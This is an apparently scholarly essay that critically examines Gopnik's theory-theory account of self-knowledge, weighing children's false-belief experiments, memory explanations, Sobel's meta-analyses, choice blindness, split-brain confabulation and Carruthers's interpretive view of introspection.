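Part of Gopnik's answer is that people have far more evidence about themselves than about others. Nichols and Stich cite a remark like this from her reply to the commentators. Ryle made a similar point about John Doe, who is always around to observe himself.

Having more evidence of the ordinary kind can't be the whole answer. A man can sit in a chair for ten minutes, do nothing that anyone could interpret, and then say he was wondering whether to repaint the kitchen. He can multiply two numbers in his head and explain how he did it. Nichols and Stich find it absurd to suppose that he infers such things from his behaviour and his memories of himself. They cite an old joke in which one behaviourist meets another in the street and says, "You're fine. How am I?" They call a version of the theory theory that allows only such evidence "the crazy version", and doubt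 that anyone holds it.

Gopnik apparently allows for some genuine perception of one's own mind. In a passage from the 1993 article that Nichols and Stich quote, she suggests that children may also have evidence from their own psychological experiences, some of which may come from genuinely perceiving what is going on in their minds. People may be able to detect some of their own mental activity "in a vague and unspecified way". She calls this "the Cartesian buzz", after Descartes.

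This is a bigger concession than the joking name suggests, because no observer can feel someone else's buzz. If the buzz exists, people have private evidence about their own minds, but Gopnik denies that it tells them what their states are *about*. Plenty of experiences seem to fit this description. For example, a man might feel that something was bothering him and have to work out from his situation that it was the unpaid gas bill.

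But it is hard to see how this could work for more specific thoughts. Nichols and Stich ask how a buzz could lead someone to conclude that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. A vague signal would be much the same whether she wanted Paris or Prague. Gopnik could make the signal more detailed, but once it carries the content of the desire, she would seem not to need a theory to know what she wants, as Nichols and Stich also argue.

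Inner speech and mental images may offer a middle option between the two. Suppose the woman finds the words "Paris at Christmas" running through her head and pictures lights on a wet street. These are quite specific, but she still has to interpret them, since she could be expressing a wish, remembering a film or dreading a visit to her in-laws. Peter Carruthers develops a view of this kind in *How we know our own minds* (2009), arguing that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other minds. This view explains the silent man in the chair much better than the buzz does. It also gives up the idea that people's evidence about themselves differs from their evidence about others only in amount.

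### From children to adults, and from past to present

Gopnik's argument is weakest where it moves from children misreporting their past states to adults reporting their present ones. This move involves two steps, from children to adults and from past states to present ones, and either could fail without the other.

Gopnik has some reason to think that adults use a later version of the four-year-old's theory. Adults clearly use a theory of mind, or something like one, to predict what other people will do, and it would be strange if they had discarded their childhood theory and started again. But people can stop using knowledge for a particular task without losing it. Many children learn to read by sounding out each letter, and their mistakes show it. A psychologist who concluded from those mistakes that adults also sound out the letters, only very fast, would be wrong about most words, even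 though adults still know the sounds and use them for unfamiliar names.

The step from errors about past states of mind to errors about present ones is harder to defend. A three-year-old who says she thought there were pencils in the tube is wrong about what she believed a minute ago, but she does now believe there are pencils in it. Likewise, the child who said she was hungry went on to eat. None of the experiments with boxes, snacks and drawers showed that a child was wrong about what she believed or wanted at the moment she spoke.

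It would be difficult to design a deceptive-box task for present beliefs. While the child still thinks there are sweets in the tube, she will answer "What do you think is in there?" correctly just by saying what she takes to be in there, without needing to understand that beliefs can be false. Her accuracy is compatible with direct access to her beliefs but doesn't support it, because a child with no such access could give the same answer by talking about the tube.

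In the deceptive-box task, the child has replaced her earlier belief by the time she hears the question, whereas an adult who says "I think it's raining" still has that belief when she finishes the sentence. One might try to close this gap by arguing that all introspection is a kind of memory, since a thought is already in the past by the time a person has reported it. This argument has some merit, but the task is hard because the child's belief has changed, not because of the delay.

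Gopnik's argument doesn't seem to have persuaded most people who work on self-knowledge. In a 2011 essay published by the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, Carruthers acknowledged that almost everyone in the field still believed in some form of privileged access to at least some judgements, decisions and desires. Van Brakel agreed with Goldman that first-person authority is real, but with Gopnik that no special way of knowing explains it. In *Interpreting self-ascriptions* (1995), he argued that the same general principles apply when people ascribe mental states to themselves and to others.

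## Are the children misjudging their minds or only forgetting?

The self question in the deceptive-box task is about what the child thought earlier, so she has to remember that belief to answer correctly. A three-year-old who says she thought there were pencils in the tube might understand false beliefs but have forgotten what she thought before the experimenter opened it. If so, we can't infer from her mistake how she knows her own mind.

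Gopnik and Astington expected this objection. They showed the children a toy house with an object inside, replaced it with another object, and asked what had been in the house at first. They kept only the children who answered correctly. So the three-year-olds who got the self question wrong could remember how things had been a moment earlier and understood that the experimenter was asking about then, not now.

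This rules out general forgetfulness, but young children might still remember what happened and forget only the beliefs that turned out to be wrong. The first object really was in the house, whereas the tube never had any sweets in it, and the child found that out before she heard the question. The question about the imaginary orange juice doesn't rule out this kind of forgetting, because nobody showed the child that she had pretended incorrectly. The snack experiment is better evidence against it, since the children who misreported their earlier hunger hadn't been wrong about anything.

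### Too many explanations

Gopnik's general answer to her critics was that they all blamed different things for the children's errors. Zelazo and Boseovski (2001), in *Video Reminders in a Representational Change Task*, mention several candidates: memory for events, memory for where information came from, working memory, and the abilities to hold back a tempting answer and to follow rules. They add that children who do better on tests of several of these abilities also tend to do better on theory-of-mind tasks.

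Gopnik's answer is a weak argument against any particular explanation, and more than one could be right. A child could forget her earlier belief and also find it hard not to blurt out "pencils".

Her answer is stronger as an argument for preferring one explanation to several. Someone who can choose a different limitation for each result can explain almost anything, and forgetting can't explain both the children's mistakes about Nicky and their mistakes about themselves.

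However, difficulty in setting aside what one knows would explain both kinds of mistake, and there is evidence that even adults have this difficulty. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) asked three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults to judge where someone with a false belief would look for an object. They used a continuous space instead of two boxes so that they could measure errors in centimetres. At every age, people's answers shifted towards where they knew the object was, regardless of how much the task demanded of their attention or memory. Children whose answers shifted more also did worse on a standard false-belief test, even after the researchers allowed for age.

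Adults obviously have the concept of a false belief, yet they can still be drawn towards the truth. A child shown a tube of Smarties must answer either "Smarties" or "pencils", with no equivalent of being off by a few centimetres, so a strong enough pull towards the truth will look just like a missing concept. Gopnik could reply that the glass in the pretence task was empty throughout, but the three-year-olds weren't drawn to say that they had pretended it was empty. This reply has some merit, though being asked about pretending may itself lead a child to put reality aside.

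### How a belief could get lost

Barreau and Morton offer the most detailed account of what might go wrong in memory. When a child sees a Smarties tube, she stores "Smarties in the tube" in a small temporary memory. When she then sees the pencils, she may keep both contents there, so she can answer the self question at once. She may instead move the old content into long-term memory and have to retrieve it. Or the new content may overwrite the old, so that she has to work out what she must have thought from what she knows about Smarties tubes.

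They suggest that younger children often overwrite their first belief with what they then see, because they have less room in memory and don't label one as "what I thought" and the other as "what I saw". If this is right, the child needs a chance to store her first belief before she discovers that it is wrong.

To test this, Barreau and Morton gave 30 children aged between three and four and a half a tube that secretly held marbles. Each child said there were Smarties in it. The experimenter emptied the tube into a bag without letting the child see the contents, showed her that the tube was empty, and put it out of sight. The child said there were Smarties in the bag, and only after that saw the marbles. The experimenter asked what she had thought was in the bag and what was really in it, then similar questions about the tube.

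Only 10 of the 30 children were right about the bag, which is typical for this age, but 18 were right about the tube. To count as right about the tube, a child had to say both that she had thought it held Smarties and that it had really held marbles. In a second experiment with 24 other children, 9 were right about the bag and 15 about the tube.

This is awkward for Gopnik, because a child whose theory has no place for false beliefs should fail both times, but some children who misreported a false belief about the bag went on to report one about the tube. Gopnik might say that children just say "Smarties" when they see a Smarties tube, but that wouldn't explain why they didn't say it in the ordinary version of the task, where the tube is also in front of them.

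Eight of the 30 children said they had thought the bag had marbles in it and that it really had Smarties in it. They clearly hadn't forgotten "Smarties", since they gave it a moment later as the answer to the wrong question. Seven of the eight were then right about the tube, compared with two of the twelve who had given the same answer to both questions about the bag. Other researchers had usually excluded children who swapped the answers, on the grounds that they were confused about reality.

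Barreau and Morton expected that asking about reality first would turn these reversed answers into correct ones. In the second experiment, this order nearly eliminated the reversed answers, but the children weren't right any more often, because more of them said "marbles" twice. Barreau and Morton explain this by adding a second temporary memory and suggesting that answering the question about reality can erase the old belief. This may be correct, but it complicates the account, and they proposed it after their prediction had failed.

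When the 30 children repeated the procedure a week later, with a pencil in the tube this time, 21 were right about the bag and 25 about the tube. Barreau and Morton attribute the improvement to the children's memory of the first session. A theory theorist could say instead that the children had learned something about beliefs from being fooled. One could test these explanations by also asking about another person in the second session. Better memory of their own experience should help children mainly with the question about themselves, while a better theory should help with both questions.

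### Do reminders help?

If three-year-olds only need help remembering, a good reminder should be enough. Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée asked children to post a picture of what they thought was in a Smarties tube into a toy postbox before anyone opened the tube. Reminding them of the picture later made them more likely to report their earlier belief. In later work by Lacohée that Barreau and Morton describe, 86% of children who had posted a picture of Smarties were right. Real Smarties hardly helped, with 44% right compared with 30% without them. In one version, Lacohée watched children who were eating the sweets claim that they had thought there were pencils in the tube.

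Barreau and Morton suggest that a picture can stand for the very Smarties the child believes are in the tube, while a handful of real Smarties are obviously different ones. Posting the picture would therefore make her store the belief along with the event. But the effect of posting a picture may not be reliable. Mitchell himself twice failed to repeat it, according to Zelazo and Boseovski. In another experiment, children drew what they thought was in a container. Later they remembered the drawing but still denied having held the belief.

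Zelazo and Boseovski tried a much stronger reminder. They filmed three-year-olds saying what a container was, revealed something unexpected inside, and played the film back. They had first trained the children to understand that a video shows what really happened. The children who saw themselves were right about both their earlier belief and the real contents for an average of 0.95 containers out of four before watching and 0.90 after. A ten-minute wait before the film made no difference. When the experimenters asked what they had said on television, the children were right about three times out of four, so they had not ignored the film.

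The second experiment, with 19 children, produced an even stranger result. This table shows how many of the four containers they got right on average:

| Question after watching the film | Average correct out of 4 |
| --- | --- |
| What did you say was in the box on television? | 3.00 |
| What's really in the box? | 2.95 |
| What did you say was in the box before I opened it? | 1.42 |
| What did you think was in the box before I opened it? | 1.37 |

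A child could therefore report that she said "Smarties" on television and then deny that she had said it before the experimenter opened the box, even though both statements referred to the same event.

A lack of information is unlikely to explain this, since the children had just heard themselves say the answer. Gopnik could take it as support for her view that three-year-olds disregard evidence their theory doesn't allow for. But it isn't clear why a faulty theory of belief should make a child wrong about what she said. Speech is a physical event, like swapping the objects in a toy house, and children remember the swap. Perhaps they assume that people only say what is true, or they repeated the words from the film without connecting them to the box.

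Other researchers found that videos do help. Mitchell and another psychologist, Saltmarsh, found this in a similar pair of experiments in 1999, though they asked each child about only one box. In an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie, which Nichols and Stich describe, a child hid a biscuit, went behind a screen while someone moved it, and then searched in the wrong place. Some children watched a video of their own search. For others, the experimenter "accidentally" rewound the tape too far, so they saw another child make the same mistake. The experimenter then asked each child where the child in the video had thought the biscuit was. Children who saw themselves were much more likely to give the right answer.

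Nichols and Stich use this to defend their *monitoring mechanism*, a proposed dedicated process that detects a person's own beliefs without using a theory. On their account, the mechanism leaves the child with a correct but faint memory of what she believed, while her immature theory of mind produces a wrong answer, which she usually gives. A replay strengthens the correct memory, but it can't help in the same way with someone else's belief because she has no such memory of it.

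That fits German and Leslie's result well. A theory theorist could answer that the child had more evidence about herself, since she remembered wanting the biscuit and choosing where to hide it. But Gopnik also says that three-year-olds ignore evidence that doesn't fit their theory, so Gopnik would need to explain why extra evidence helped here. Nichols and Stich face a similar problem with Zelazo and Boseovski's experiments, where replaying the child's own words should have strengthened the memory but had no effect. Nichols and Stich cite German and Leslie's study as forthcoming and give no figures, so it is weak evidence against results that conflict with it.

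### Are questions about oneself easier?

Memory aids are relevant to why children get the self question wrong. A separate objection to Gopnik's argument is that children aren't equally good at judging themselves and other people. For example, in an experiment by Wimmer and colleagues, three-year-olds were better at judging whether they themselves knew what was in a box than whether another child did. The desire tasks can't show whether children are equally good at both, because the questions about self and other were too different.

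Gopnik and Slaughter's own data include another example, as Nichols and Stich point out. Each child looked at a drawing of a turtle that seemed to be standing up from one side of the table and lying on its back from the other. She then swapped seats with the experimenter, who asked how she had seen the turtle before. Seventy-five per cent of the three-year-olds were right, which surprised Gopnik and Slaughter. When other researchers asked how a person across the table saw the turtle, only 33% to 50% of children were right. The children who swapped seats may have just repeated their first answer, but most children in the deceptive-box task don't repeat theirs, although they could.

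Sobel reports that in 2017 Paul Harris, Bei Yang and Yixin Cui found that two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say "I don't know" than to tell someone else "You don't know". The children were also more likely to ask whether other people knew something than whether they themselves did. This suggests that children notice their own ignorance early, before they can pass a false-belief test. But adults ask small children questions all day, and a child who can't answer has an obvious reason to say "I don't know". She has much less reason to tell an adult what the adult doesn't know.

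The deceptive-box task allows a closer comparison because researchers have asked both questions so many times. In 2001, Wellman, Cross and Watson found no significant difference between children's answers about themselves and about others. They took this as evidence against the idea that children understand themselves first and use that to understand others. Their analysis also contained a hint that the difference might change with age, but the effect was small (*f* = 0.12) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Since they averaged over all ages, an advantage for the question about themselves among younger children could have cancelled out an advantage for the question about others among older ones.

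Sobel investigated this with three analyses. The first covered 91 papers and datasets with 244 groups of children. The second used the 37 of these in which the same children had answered both questions. The third covered 1,231 children between three and five whom his laboratory at Brown University had tested from 2001 to 2012, mostly with a crayon box full of birthday candles. In all three, younger three-year-olds did better on the self question, and older four-year-olds did better on the other question.

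The effect is small. In the first analysis, age and type of question together accounted for 28% of the variation between groups, and letting the gap between the questions change with age explained only about one percentage point more. In Sobel's own sample, children were right about the other person 55% of the time and about themselves 52% of the time. Children improved on both questions as they got older, but with each month of age, the odds of a correct answer about themselves fell by about 4% relative to the odds of a correct answer about the other person.

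Small studies would usually miss an effect of this size. Sobel drew thousands of random samples from his 1,231 children to see how often it would show up. With 30 children in each age group, it was statistically significant in about 11% of the samples, and even with 200 in each group it was significant in only 44%. The studies in his second analysis had about 35 children on average. (The simulation assumes that the true effect is as large as the one in his sample. If it is smaller, the chances are worse still.)

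The order of the questions might explain the result. Sobel's laboratory always asked about the other person first, and some children may just change their answer when a second question sounds like the first. Sobel replies that children who were right the first time switched about as often as those who were wrong (36% against 34%).

This reply doesn't work, because random switching would make the self question look easier for younger children and harder for older ones, which is what Sobel found. Suppose a third of all children, whatever their age, switch answers between the first question and the second. If 20 out of 100 younger children get the first question right, about 13 of them will stay right and about 27 of the others will switch to the right answer, so 40 will be right on the second question. If 80 out of 100 older children get the first question right, only about 60 will be right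 on the second.

His better reply is that in 37 of the 70 groups in his second analysis, researchers always asked the self question first. Switching should have produced the opposite pattern in those groups, but the pattern was the same.

### Early access or a change of attention?

Sobel tentatively suggests that young children may have some privileged access to what they know, and that the self question later becomes a test of memory. He draws on Harris's proposal that we have privileged access only to beliefs we still take to be true. Once we find out that a belief was wrong, we revise it and have to reconstruct what we used to think.

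This is close to what Barreau and Morton say about overwriting, and it would only partly support Gopnik. Children would need a theory to answer the self question, as she says, but only because the belief is gone. Someone asked what they think *now* doesn't have that problem.

Sobel uses *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think you knew all along what you have only just found out, to explain why four-year-olds find the self question harder than the question about another person. In a 2007 study he cites, preschoolers with more hindsight bias did worse on sets of false-belief tests that included self questions, but the link was not significant when the tests were only about other people. In a later study, four-year-olds showed more hindsight bias than three- or five-year-olds, but the differences were marginal or not significant.

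The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Sommerville and colleagues found that knowing the truth also distorts judgements about *other* people's beliefs, so Sobel's idea works only if the distortion is worse for one's own past beliefs at around age four. His explanation of the early advantage is also incomplete. Three-year-olds may do better on the question about themselves than on the one about someone else, but most still get it wrong, so any access they have to their own beliefs doesn't help them much once the box is open.

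One possible answer for a theory theorist is that the two questions have much in common. In Sobel's sample, children who were right about themselves had 2.7 times the odds of being right about the other person, even after he allowed for age. A shared theory would explain this, and the small remaining gap might come from differences in memory, attention or wording. Older children also do better on questions about other people's beliefs than on questions about their own, which is hard for a believer in privileged access to explain.

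Another answer, which Sobel considers, is that once children realise that beliefs are hidden causes of what people do, their attention shifts to other people's beliefs, because there is more about other people to explain. This would fit Gopnik's general picture, but it's an explanation after the fact, and accepting it means giving up the simple prediction that the two questions should be equally hard.

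The reversal at four may not happen everywhere. In *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding* (2026), Saçkes, Işıtan and colleagues, including Sobel, tested 493 children in Turkey. In the first study, where the average age was about four and a half, 70% were right about themselves and only 31% about someone else. But the children always heard the self question first, and some heard quite different wordings for the two questions. The second study fixed both problems, and children with an average age of almost exactly five still did better on the self question, by 69% to 53%. Sobel's earlier result would suggest the opposite at that age.

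Turkish speakers have to mark whether they saw something happen or know about it in some other way. Turkish also has a verb, *sanmak*, for thinking something that isn't so. Saçkes and colleagues suggest that marking sources may train children to keep track of what they knew and when, but they didn't test this. The verb can't explain the whole advantage, since the advantage also appeared in the second study with the ordinary verb for "think". If they are right about the markers, children would be learning through language to keep track of their own beliefs. Gopnik could partly welcome that, but she would still have to explain why children learn to track their own beliefs before they learn to track other people's.

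### Infants and the change at four

The experiments with infants count against a change at four only if infants already have the concept of false belief that older children use, and it isn't certain that they do. In a well-known experiment by Victoria Southgate and colleagues, two-year-olds watched a puppet hide an object in front of an actor. While the actor looked away, the puppet moved the object and then took it away. The children tended to look towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect to find it. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018) describes an unsuccessful attempt to replicate this result with children aged two to four. The journal *Cognitive Development* devoted a special issue to similar replication attempts that year.

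Some studies have succeeded, including one cited by Saçkes and colleagues in which children from three traditional non-Western societies did about as well as Western children on a nonverbal false-belief test. But even a reliable result wouldn't settle what the infants understand. They may look longer at a scene because its colours, shapes or movements differ from what they saw earlier, without considering what anyone believes.

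Even if infants respond to other people's perspectives, a real change could still happen at four. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) distinguish a practical ability to take someone's perspective from a later, theoretical ability to "confront" perspectives with one another. A toddler with the practical ability can follow what another person is doing without comparing that person's view with her own. Only the later ability allows children to understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. To answer the self question, a child has to compare what she thought with what she has since seen. She could therefore have the practical ability from infancy and still say "pencils" at three.

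## Do adults also infer what they think?

Experiments with children can't show on their own how adults know what they currently believe and want. Gopnik also needs examples of adults misreporting their current beliefs or desires, preferably after someone has given them misleading evidence about themselves.

Psychologists have found that adults make many mistakes about themselves, but most are about the causes of their mental states rather than the states themselves. Suppose a woman leaves a party early and says she wants to go home because she's tired, when she actually wants to go because her former boss has just arrived. She is wrong about why she wants to go home, but she does want to go. She would be wrong about the state itself if she said she wanted to go home when she really wanted to stay.

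Mistakes about causes give little support to Gopnik's argument, because her opponents accept that people need a theory to work out causes. The same goes for the children's mistakes about how they knew what was in a drawer.

### Four pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They proposed that people explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what causes what. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may just have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

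In their best-known experiment, they set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

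Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Even if the denials were sincere, they were about causes. A shopper who said the pair on the right was the best presumably did think so. She may even have been right about her reason. If the last pair she handled seemed to have a finer knit, she chose it for its knit, and its position explains why the knit seemed finer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision for the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

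Another experiment in the review, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, is more relevant to Gopnik because it compared people with outside observers. Women read a long file about a job applicant and made four judgements about her. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the file described her as attractive or said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't seen the file said how they thought such details would affect their own judgements.

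The table shows the results as correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories. They also proposed that an accurate self-report is evidence of introspection only if it is *more* accurate than an observer's guess.

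But each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so it is weak evidence about whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the data, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) applied the same standard with much better data in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices each, always between two rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reported weights with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study,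 about films. The researchers also described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes seem to have used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the others' reports were nearly as accurate. Most importantly, participants did better than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

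So Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too sweeping. People can sometimes report what influenced them better than a well-informed observer can, at least when they make many similar choices and know from the start to pay attention to how they choose. This may not hold for every kind of choice. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found limited insight among 471 participants, though each made only 27 choices, few for estimating the importance of nine features.

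Morris and colleagues may not have found privileged access in the strict sense. A participant might have said to herself "too much traffic" while looking at a home and later remembered saying it, which is evidence the observers didn't have. The finding does count against the idea that people know themselves *only* by watching their own behaviour, but Nichols and Stich doubted that anyone held that view.

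### When people get their attitudes wrong

Nisbett and Wilson were sceptical about people's knowledge of their own mental processes, though they are sometimes cited as if they had shown that people don't know their own minds. They say that "we do indeed have direct access to a great storehouse of private knowledge", which includes the focus of a person's attention and her current sensations. They add that people at least know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

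However, some of the older experiments they review do concern states. In one kind, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who believe they chose freely to write it tend to report an opinion closer to the essay's afterwards, while those the experimenter forced or heavily bribed don't. A theory theorist would expect roughly this result. Anyone who sees a person freely defend a policy will assume that she supports it, and she may assume the same about herself.

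But writing the essay may have changed her opinion, in which case she reports it correctly. Nearly all the evidence in this area has this problem. To show that someone has misreported a current attitude, we need to know the attitude without relying on the report, and there is rarely a good way to do that.

Past attitudes are easier to check. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and reminded them that their recollections would be checked against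 their earlier answers.

Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered their original views accurately. But participants who had supported busing recalled, on average, that they had originally opposed it. They remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did.

This closely resembles the deceptive-box task, since the students described their old opinion as if it had matched their new one. It helps Gopnik by showing that older people can make the same sort of mistake. But it also weakens her explanation of the children's mistake, because teenagers understand that people can change their minds. If they can still lose track of an earlier opinion, a three-year-old might do so too, whatever the child's theory of mind is like.

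Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed pictures of snakes to people with a snake phobia while playing a sound that these people believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not when they saw a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but believed they were irrelevant. Yet the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

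If the false heartbeats made participants less afraid, then they failed to report a change in what they were feeling at the time. But they may have been just as afraid and a little braver. The result also raises a difficulty for Gopnik, because if people learn how frightened they are from evidence like a pounding heart, false evidence should have changed what they said about their fear, and it didn't.

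### Defending the opposite opinion

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody had built a programme of experiments on it. Their group had recently found a way to continue the work using a conjuring trick.

Researchers showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes they secretly swapped in the other one. Most people didn't notice, and they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected seconds earlier. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might say he preferred blondes. In interviews afterwards, 84% of people said they would have noticed such a swap. The researchers called this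 *choice blindness*.

These explanations are examples of *confabulation*, which means making up a false account of one's own states or reasons without realizing it. They can't be memories of what led to the choice, because the person never made that choice. So choice blindness is good evidence that people can invent causes without noticing. It's less clear whether the man is wrong about what he prefers now.

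Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden to use large-scale surveillance of email to combat crime and terrorism. By the time a participant turned back to the first page, glue had pulled off a strip of paper, reversing two of the statements she then read aloud. For instance, "forbidden" had become "permitted", but her rating was the same. The experimenter summed up the opinion this implied and asked her to explain it.

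The participants corrected just under half of the reversed statements, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. They missed fewer reversals when their opinions were strong, but still missed 31% of those where they had originally chosen 1 or 9.

A participant who defends surveillance may have misread her own attitude by treating the form as evidence of it. But she may instead have changed her mind when she saw her supposed answer, or never had a settled view. She may also still oppose surveillance but assume she had some reason for the rating, and try to reconstruct it. She is clearly wrong about her current attitude only if she had a firm one, still holds it and sincerely denies it.

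Some evidence suggests that people really do change their minds. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that choice blindness has been replicated in many domains, and that people come to like the rejected option more than they did before, at least for a few seconds. So when a man says he prefers the blonde he had rejected, it may be true by then.

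Studies of political opinion have had mixed results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign so that they seemed to support the opposing side. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some became more willing to change their vote. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried this in Buenos Aires just before a presidential election. In face-to-face interviews with 56 people, participants noticed 40% of the altered answers, but no one who favoured either candidate changed their voting intention. Some said that the questions hadn't touched on their real political beliefs.

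In a much larger online version, people didn't ask to change 55% of the altered answers when given the chance. But they were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even the altered ones they left alone. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people unconsciously detected the alterations. If they're right, people still held their original opinions and were endorsing something they didn't fully believe, which would come closer to supporting Gopnik's argument. However, the altered answers were always close to the middle of the scale, and people may just be less confident about mild opinions.

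*Depolarizing American voters*, which reports a similar study in the United States, suggests that participants interpret their own survey responses and infer the reasons behind them. That seems right about the reasons they give, but it doesn't follow that someone who hasn't just seen a doctored form infers what she thinks about surveillance.

### The patient who went for a Coke

Some dramatic cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. An experimenter can flash a picture to one side of a patient's view so briefly that only one hemisphere receives it. After the operation, little information about the picture can reach the other hemisphere.

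Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The shovel matched the snow scene, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech hadn't seen that scene. He explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

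That is a mistake about a cause. In another case, the experimenter flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up, and when the experimenter asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. Carruthers features this case prominently in his 2009 article because the patient seems to be wrong about his current intention. He reported a plan to get a drink, but he got up because of the instruction to walk.

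This is probably the clearest example of someone misreporting a present state. But the patient's left hemisphere may have noticed that he was walking and formed a plan to fetch a drink, in which case his answer was true when he gave it. And if people have a mechanism that monitors their intentions directly, the surgery may have cut it off from the right hemisphere, so a failure here doesn't show that it fails in anyone else. The case does show that a confabulated intention can feel just like a real one, since the patient doesn't say he's guessing.

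### Interpreting one's own inner speech

Carruthers argues that people always interpret themselves, and that such patients just have worse evidence. In his account, what people see, hear and feel becomes available to many mental systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. Mental images and inner speech become available in the same way, because the brain produces them with the same systems it uses for seeing and hearing.

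One of the systems that receives all this is the *mind-reading system*, Carruthers's name for whatever people use to work out what others think. It needs to receive sights and sounds because they are its evidence about other people. But it doesn't receive the person's own beliefs, desires and decisions, so to attribute these to her, it has to interpret the evidence it does receive.

On this account, when the words "Paris at Christmas" run through the woman's head, her mind-reading system receives the words but not the desire behind them. It has to work out what they express, as it would if a colleague had said them. It does this so quickly that she doesn't notice the interpretation and simply believes she wants to go.

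Carruthers accepts that people have access to their experiences. He thinks the mind-reading system can recognise pains, images and inner speech without interpreting behaviour, so his scepticism covers roughly the same states as Gopnik's.

Gopnik thinks that children learn their theory of mind, while Carruthers thinks that the mind-reading system is largely innate, though people learn a great deal that helps them use it. The experiments with infants therefore fit his view, and he can explain three-year-olds' mistakes by saying that the tasks make other demands on them. But then he can't use those mistakes, as Gopnik does, to show that children are using an incomplete theory, so he has to rely much more on evidence from adults.

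This makes his case depend heavily on confabulation. A critic can agree that adults interpret themselves when they have to explain a choice they never made, and still hold that they normally know their beliefs directly. Carruthers answers that people can't tell when they're confabulating, and that defenders of this mixed view need to say when people use each method. The first point shows that the feeling of direct knowledge is unreliable, but not that direct knowledge doesn't exist. The second is a reasonable demand, and defenders could meet it more easily if they had evidence of people knowing their thoughts when they had nothing to interpret.

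### Thinking aloud and thinking without words

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports against Nisbett and Wilson's criticism. They argued that people are unreliable when they explain their thinking afterwards, but much more reliable when they report their thoughts during a task. For example, someone multiplying 36 by 24 may say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". Researchers can check such a report against the steps the calculation requires, the time it takes and the errors the person makes. Later comparisons partly supported this view, finding that people who reported their thoughts only after a task forgot or made up a good deal.

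This is good evidence that adults aren't generally ignorant of what they are thinking. Carruthers can accept it, but he replies that people who think aloud are *expressing* their thoughts, not describing them. The person doing the sum says aloud what she would otherwise have said silently, and she can do so without forming any belief about her own mind. If she then says "I was carrying the two", she can rely on the words she has just heard herself say. This seems a fair reply, especially for tasks that people do largely in words. It also allows people to be right about their own thoughts much of the time.

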